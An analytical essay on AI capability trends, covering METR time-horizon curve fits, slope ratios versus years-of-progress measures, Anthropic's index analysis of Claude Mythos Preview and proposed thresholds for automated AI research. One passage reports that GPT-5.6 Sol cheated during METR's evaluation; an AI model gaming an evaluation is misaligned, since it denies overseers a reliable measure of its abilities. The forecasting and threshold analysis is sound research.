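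A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear (an exponential horizon), quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It fitted one model to all the successes and failures and let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The latest AI model in the main data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. All four shapes had a Brier score of about 0.067 and very similar scores for predicting omitted results. When projected forward, the levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, whereas the other three all reached it eventually.

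A METR researcher replied that results from before 2023 would probably rule out some of the shapes. The analyst added those results, and the fits remained nearly equal. The older models introduced a visible bend that a single smooth curve fit poorly, but the reanalysis did not include a curve with a breakpoint.

The tie is partly due to the scoring. If the test omits one task result at a time, the statistical model can still estimate the AI system's ability from its other results, so the assumed trajectory hardly affects the score. Predicting the ability of systems released later, as Epoch AI does, is a harder test and more relevant to forecasts.

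Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that growth may already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

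The comparison favours the sigmoid by design, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. A 20% error is 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon but only 12 seconds on a one-minute horizon. A fit to the horizon itself therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, and a curve that is wrong by a factor of two for every early model can still score well. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and there were no later models to test it on.

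The choice of scale affects the meaning of the inflection too. Dividing the sigmoid's slope by its height gives its proportional growth rate:

$$\frac{h'(t)}{h(t)} = \delta_1\left(1 - \frac{h(t)}{\gamma}\right)$$

The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart the curve never accelerates, so it cannot reproduce the faster growth that Epoch AI and METR found from 2024 onwards.

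Later models provide a direct check on the inflection date. The sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passes close to that value, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, on the same tasks, was 4 hours and 49 minutes, although the 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

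On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's lower re-estimates for that model, seven to eight hours, are still slightly above the ceiling, and a sigmoid would not yet have reached its ceiling eight months after its inflection. The mid-2025 inflection date therefore looks wrong. A later inflection is still possible, because refitting a sigmoid to the new data can give a higher ceiling.

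Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the capability of the underlying language model by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. The sigmoid for the underlying model, whose capability comes from training on text, has its inflection in November 2024, and the one for reasoning has its inflection in June 2026. On this view, growth looked exponential because reasoning took over as the older source of progress ran out, and growth will continue only if another breakthrough follows.

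They prove a simplified version of this claim for a product of $k$ sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced at intervals of $\alpha$. Between the first inflection and the last, capability at time $x$ is approximately

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

The proportional growth rate, $k - x/\alpha$, is the derivative of the exponent and declines steadily to zero. So a regular sequence of breakthroughs of this kind produces continued but slowing growth on a logarithmic scale. An acceleration like that of 2024 requires a breakthrough that is larger than its predecessors or that enters as a new factor. The fitted model allows this because its reasoning factor applies only to models trained to reason.

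The fitted model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so horizons from before then provide little evidence about which is right. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol near that date, in June 2026, but the model cheated, so METR could not robustly estimate its horizon. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present their model as an alternative to it, not as a forecast. Distinguishing the two curves will require reliable horizons for models released after mid-2026, which METR can obtain only with more long tasks.

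## Measuring a jump against the earlier trend

Fitting rival curves requires scores from later models, which can take months to arrive. When a new model first beats the trend, an analyst can only measure how far above the earlier line it is. The analyst can convert the excess into years of progress at the earlier rate, or divide the recent rate of progress by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. The same scores can look modest when measured in years and dramatic when measured by slope ratio.

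### Years of earlier progress

If a model scores $J$ points above the trend, and the trend had been rising by $r_0$ points a year, the excess is worth

$$E = \frac{J}{r_0}$$

years of progress. In the series 10, 20, 30 and 50, the fourth release's excess of 10 points is worth one release interval. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change $E$, just as it doesn't change the slope ratio.

AI Impacts used this measure in its survey of sudden advances in the history of technology. It looked for single advances worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and classed those worth more than 100 years as large. Across nearly 40 trends, it found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years on at least one metric. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive. None of the ten came from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from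 1984 to 2018 contained no ten-year jump, and their most notable jump was worth about four years.

These thresholds suit slow trends. A 5-point gain equals 50 years of progress for an ability improving by 0.1 points a year, but less than four months of progress at 16 points a year. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. For AI, a jump even a few months beyond the trend could matter, because that may be all the time a developer has to prepare safeguards.

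### How a short window inflates the slope ratio

Suppose the trend was 16 points a year and a new model scores 8 points more than its predecessor. If the two models came out two months apart, the trend predicts a gain of 2.7 points, so progress was 3 times as fast as before. If the developer had released the same model two months later, the trend would have predicted 5.3 points, and progress would have been only 1.5 times as fast as before.

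The two measures are closely related. If a level shift of $J$ points happens within a window of $w$ years, the total rise is $r_0 w + J$. Dividing by the rise that the trend predicts gives the slope ratio:

$$R = \frac{r_0 w + J}{r_0 w} = 1 + \frac{E}{w}$$

The next table applies this to a step of 5.8 points on a trend of 13.6 points a year.

| Window | Total rise | Excess in months of progress | Slope ratio |
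|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 19.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 33.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

A level shift can produce a slope ratio of any size if the window is short enough, but the ratio falls back towards 1 as the window lengthens. After a true slope change, the ratio stays at its new value and the excess over the earlier trend keeps growing. An analyst can therefore tell the two apart by recalculating both measures as new models arrive.

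Short windows also magnify the effect of random error. If the trend is 16 points a year, a 2-point error in the last score changes the ratio by 0.75 over a two-month window, but by only 0.125 over a one-year window.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced a test for acceleration based on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of the ECI.

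The AECI uses the same statistical model as the ECI but different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores.

For the test, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and keeps only the models that advanced its frontier. It fits one line before a breakpoint and another after it, then calculates the slope ratio. It did this three times, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. These are the lowest and highest results:

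| Breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later slope. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on one new score and a two-month interval.

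Converting the ratios into months of progress removes much of the disagreement. Rearranging the formula gives $E = (R - 1)w$, which is about 3.8 months for the first row and 6.6 months for the second. These figures are rough because a fitted line need not pass through the scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, allows a direct calculation. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, an excess of 5.1 months.

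The choice of measure greatly affects forecasts. Five ECI points once corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If AECI points are similar, a sustained rate of 67.4 points a year would mean more than 13 doublings a year instead of about three. An excess of five months that doesn't grow would only bring each future milestone forward by five months.

### Checks on the bend

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio was stable. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. This second check is valuable because the latest score always has the most influence on the end of a line. Anthropic doesn't give numerical results for either check. It concludes that the trend bent upwards, but that the size of the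 bend varied significantly with the data and method.

The choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty in comparing Mythos Preview with the earlier trend. Another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the things the model does well. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely.

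The published error bars may be too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and any two such samples share most of their contents. For a simple average, the spread across samples of this kind (drawn without replacement) is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

times the ordinary standard error. If the same is roughly true of the AECI, the intervals should be about twice as wide. In a later edition of the index, the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview has an interval from 156.2 to 162.8, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. An excess of 5.8 points is then more than three standard errors, but if the standard error is really twice as large, the excess is less than two. Neither figure includes the uncertainty in the trend line itself.

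### What later models showed

The first new evidence came from Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. It was 1.0 points above the earlier trend line, within the error bars. Anthropic scored the next model, Opus 4.8, on a smaller set of 11 evaluations, where it got 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later described both Opus models as on-trend.

Neither model changed the slope ratio, because the test counts only frontier models and neither beat Mythos Preview. Counting only frontier models leaves out useful evidence, since the full data showed that Anthropic was still releasing models that fit the earlier trend.

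In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its greater size. On this reading, Anthropic's models were following two parallel lines, one for each size class. However, Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally only since 24 February, less than two months before Opus 4.7 came out.

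The next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, was a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, gives it an AECI of 161.3. The highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview had 158.9 in the same edition of the index. That is a gain of 2.4 points in 63 days, or 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate.

Claude Opus 5 followed in late July with a score of 162.1. The next table compares both scores with rough predictions, which start from Mythos Preview's 158.9 and use the slopes given above. The old line starts 5.8 points lower.

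| If Mythos Preview was | Predicted for Mythos 5 | Predicted for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| an outlier | 155.5 | 157.1 |
| a level shift | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| a slope change of 1.86 | 163.9 | 167.4 |
| a slope change of 4.3 | 170.5 | 178.9 |
| **Measured (95% interval)** | **161.3 (157.3–165.4)** | **162.1 (158.0–167.3)** |

The prediction for a level shift is closest to both scores. Both scores are far below the prediction for a slope change of 4.3, and would be even if the intervals were twice as wide. A slope change of 1.86 is harder to exclude because its prediction for Mythos 5 is well inside the interval and its prediction for Opus 5 is only just outside. Opus 5 also wasn't Anthropic's largest model, so its score may understate what the company could build by then.

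The outlier row falls outside both published intervals, though wider intervals would include it. Still, three models have now scored well above the earlier trend line, and chance is unlikely to explain all three. A shared error is more plausible, since benchmarks that suit one recent Claude model may also suit the others.

Anthropic also reads the June result as a level shift. If Mythos Preview had started a trend in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, the line seemed to have "simply shifted up". METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, although the tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's ability.

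Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, places it on the Mythos line. Whatever raised the Mythos models above the trend apparently raised Opus 5 too. Anthropic sees no further change of slope but calls the evidence inconclusive. It also left Opus 5 out of the frontier series because the model's score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

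Comparing scores from different editions can easily mislead, because each new edition refits the whole index and changes old scores. Mythos Preview is at about 161 on the chart in the April system card. Someone who compared that score with Mythos 5's 161.3 would conclude that Anthropic had made no progress in two months.

### One company's trend and the public index

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, and the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the public ECI. Naam used Claude Opus to convert Anthropic's score to the public scale, and the result looked much less impressive than Anthropic's chart.

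The conversion is questionable. Most converted scores match Epoch AI's published values, but at least one, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't. With so few links between the internal and public data, a small conversion error could create or remove an excess of a few points.

Even a perfect conversion would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides use different baselines. Anthropic compares the model with earlier Anthropic models, while the public index compares it with the whole industry. On the public index, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives 156 for Anthropic's model of 5 February and 160 for OpenAI's model of 5 March. If Anthropic's trend was a few points behind the industry's, a model could be well above Anthropic's trend but only slightly above the industry's.

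We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that one AECI point equals one ECI point, that both of those models were on their respective trends, and that both trends rise by 13.6 points a year. On 7 April, Anthropic's trend would then have been at 158.3 and the industry's at 161.2. A model 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend would have been only 2.9 points above the industry's, or about two and a half months ahead of it.

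The right baseline depends on the purpose. The industry trend is more relevant for predicting when a dangerous capability will first exist anywhere. Comparing Claude models with each other makes more sense for finding out whether something changed inside Anthropic, as thezvi also argues. But outsiders can't see most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's chart, and a company may improve faster on tests it uses every day than on tests it rarely looks at.

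### From a bend to its cause

A slope ratio can show that progress sped up but not why. Anthropic is interested in the cause because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace its research staff at competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. A ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 is close to or above the required doubling, so the decision depended on whether automation was plausibly a substantial reason for the speedup.

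Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. The most direct is that it traced the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the research details are sensitive, but it gave some external reviewers more information.

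The bend also can't show how much Mythos Preview itself accelerates research, because only earlier models could have helped to build it. Anyone can check this argument, but it doesn't rule out that those earlier models contributed to the bend.

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. According to the Opus 4.7 system card, this was an informal poll with 130 voluntary responses, and the company doubts that such quick reactions give reliable figures. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thinks doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large.

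This estimate depends heavily on how strongly progress responds to productivity. Suppose that a productivity gain of $u$ speeds up progress by a factor of $u^{\varepsilon}$. If a doubling needs a gain of about 40, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

and the fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the same fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. That implies an $\varepsilon$ of 0.40, and a doubling would then need a gain of only about 5.6. Anthropic did not publish the value it used, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is better supported. Both are below the threshold, though Greenblatt's is not far below it. The models that helped to build Mythos Preview were less capable, so their effect was presumably smaller than either estimate.

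Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or different from what they had assumed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that nobody reported. Outsiders can't check these cases.

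The public can verify only the argument about timing, which gives the least evidence about the cause. The later models provide some indirect support for Anthropic's conclusion. If AI assistance had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, the gap above the old trend line should have grown between April and July, but it did not. However, a single burst of AI-assisted progress would also look like a level shift, so the shape of the curve can't show what caused the jump.

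Anthropic has published only some of its internal measures of research speed. In June, the company said the effect of AI assistance was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and in July it said only that the effect was "short" of one. The change in wording may mean nothing, but readers do not have the full figures to judge.

### Safety thresholds based on the rate of progress

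In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a common threshold for automated AI research that outsiders could check. It would be crossed when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Their main proposal for measuring progress is the ECI. If $C_n$ is the score of a company's latest frontier model and $t_n$ its release date, the test is

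$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \geq 5\,r_0, \qquad t_n - t_{n-k} \geq 3 \text{ months}$$

where $k$ counts back to the most recent frontier model that came out at least three months earlier. The rule against shorter windows limits the inflation of the ratio by rapid releases.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to two years of progress in one. Anterola and colleagues treat these as equivalent if "several months" means three, and the formula for excess progress shows why:

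$$(5 - 1) \times 3 \text{ months} = 12 \text{ months}, \qquad (2 - 1) \times 12 \text{ months} = 12 \text{ months}$$

Both thresholds require progress to get one year ahead of the trend. Google DeepMind's policy mentions only a substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either.

The two rules still treat a slow, lasting acceleration differently. If progress ran at three times its old rate for a year, it would end the year two years ahead of the trend. That would meet Anthropic's numerical condition but never reach the factor of five. Anterola and colleagues intend their rule as a minimum that every company could accept, and companies could adopt stricter rules.

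Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using approximate scores from Anthropic's chart. For the baseline, they took the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives 16.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview, so they measured from Opus 4.5:

$$\frac{161 - 145}{134} \times 365 \approx 43.6 \text{ points a year}, \qquad \frac{43.6}{16.4} \approx 2.66$$

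The ratio is 3.29 when measured from Opus 4.6 instead, 61 days earlier. Both ratios are below the threshold of five. To cross it, a company would have to gain about 20 points on Epoch AI's scale in three months, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The calculation shows that measuring from an earlier model instead of from the trend line can make an ordinary model look like an acceleration if the earlier model was unusually weak. The extended baseline passes through about 150 at the release of Opus 4.5, which scored only 145, so part of the later rise was a return to the trend. The ratio of 2.66 over 134 days implies about 7.3 months of extra progress, but Mythos Preview was only 4.8 points above the extended line, which is equivalent to 3.5 months.

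The ratio also depends on which dates are used. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date a model became available inside the company, but developers don't always publish it. The first internal version of Mythos Preview dates from 24 February. Using that date while keeping the public release date of Opus 4.5 would shorten the window to 92 days and raise the ratio to 3.9. But the early version may have scored lower than the final one, and a fair comparison would also need the internal date of Opus 4.5. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that external auditors may need access to unreleased models.

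A high threshold protects well against noise. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the ratio over three months has a standard error of about 0.7. For a series with no acceleration, the measured ratio would have to be almost six standard errors too high to reach a threshold of five. A threshold of two over three months is much less reliable, because chance alone would push the ratio past it about 7% of the time. A threshold of two over a full year is as safe as a threshold of five over three months, because both require the same excess in points.

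A company has to fix the baseline period in advance. If it kept updating the baseline with recent models, a gradual acceleration would raise $r_0$ along with the current rate, and the ratio might never reach five. The choice of benchmarks is also a problem, because an index needs new ones as models improve and each addition could change the slope.

The proposed test does not by itself establish that AI caused an acceleration, so Anterola and colleagues suggest also checking whether progress was especially fast on benchmarks of AI research and whether the company had suddenly started using more computing power. They also argue that an acceleration might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons would grow faster too. On that view, whether defences can keep up with the gains in Mythos Preview matters more than the dispute over who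 or what produced them.
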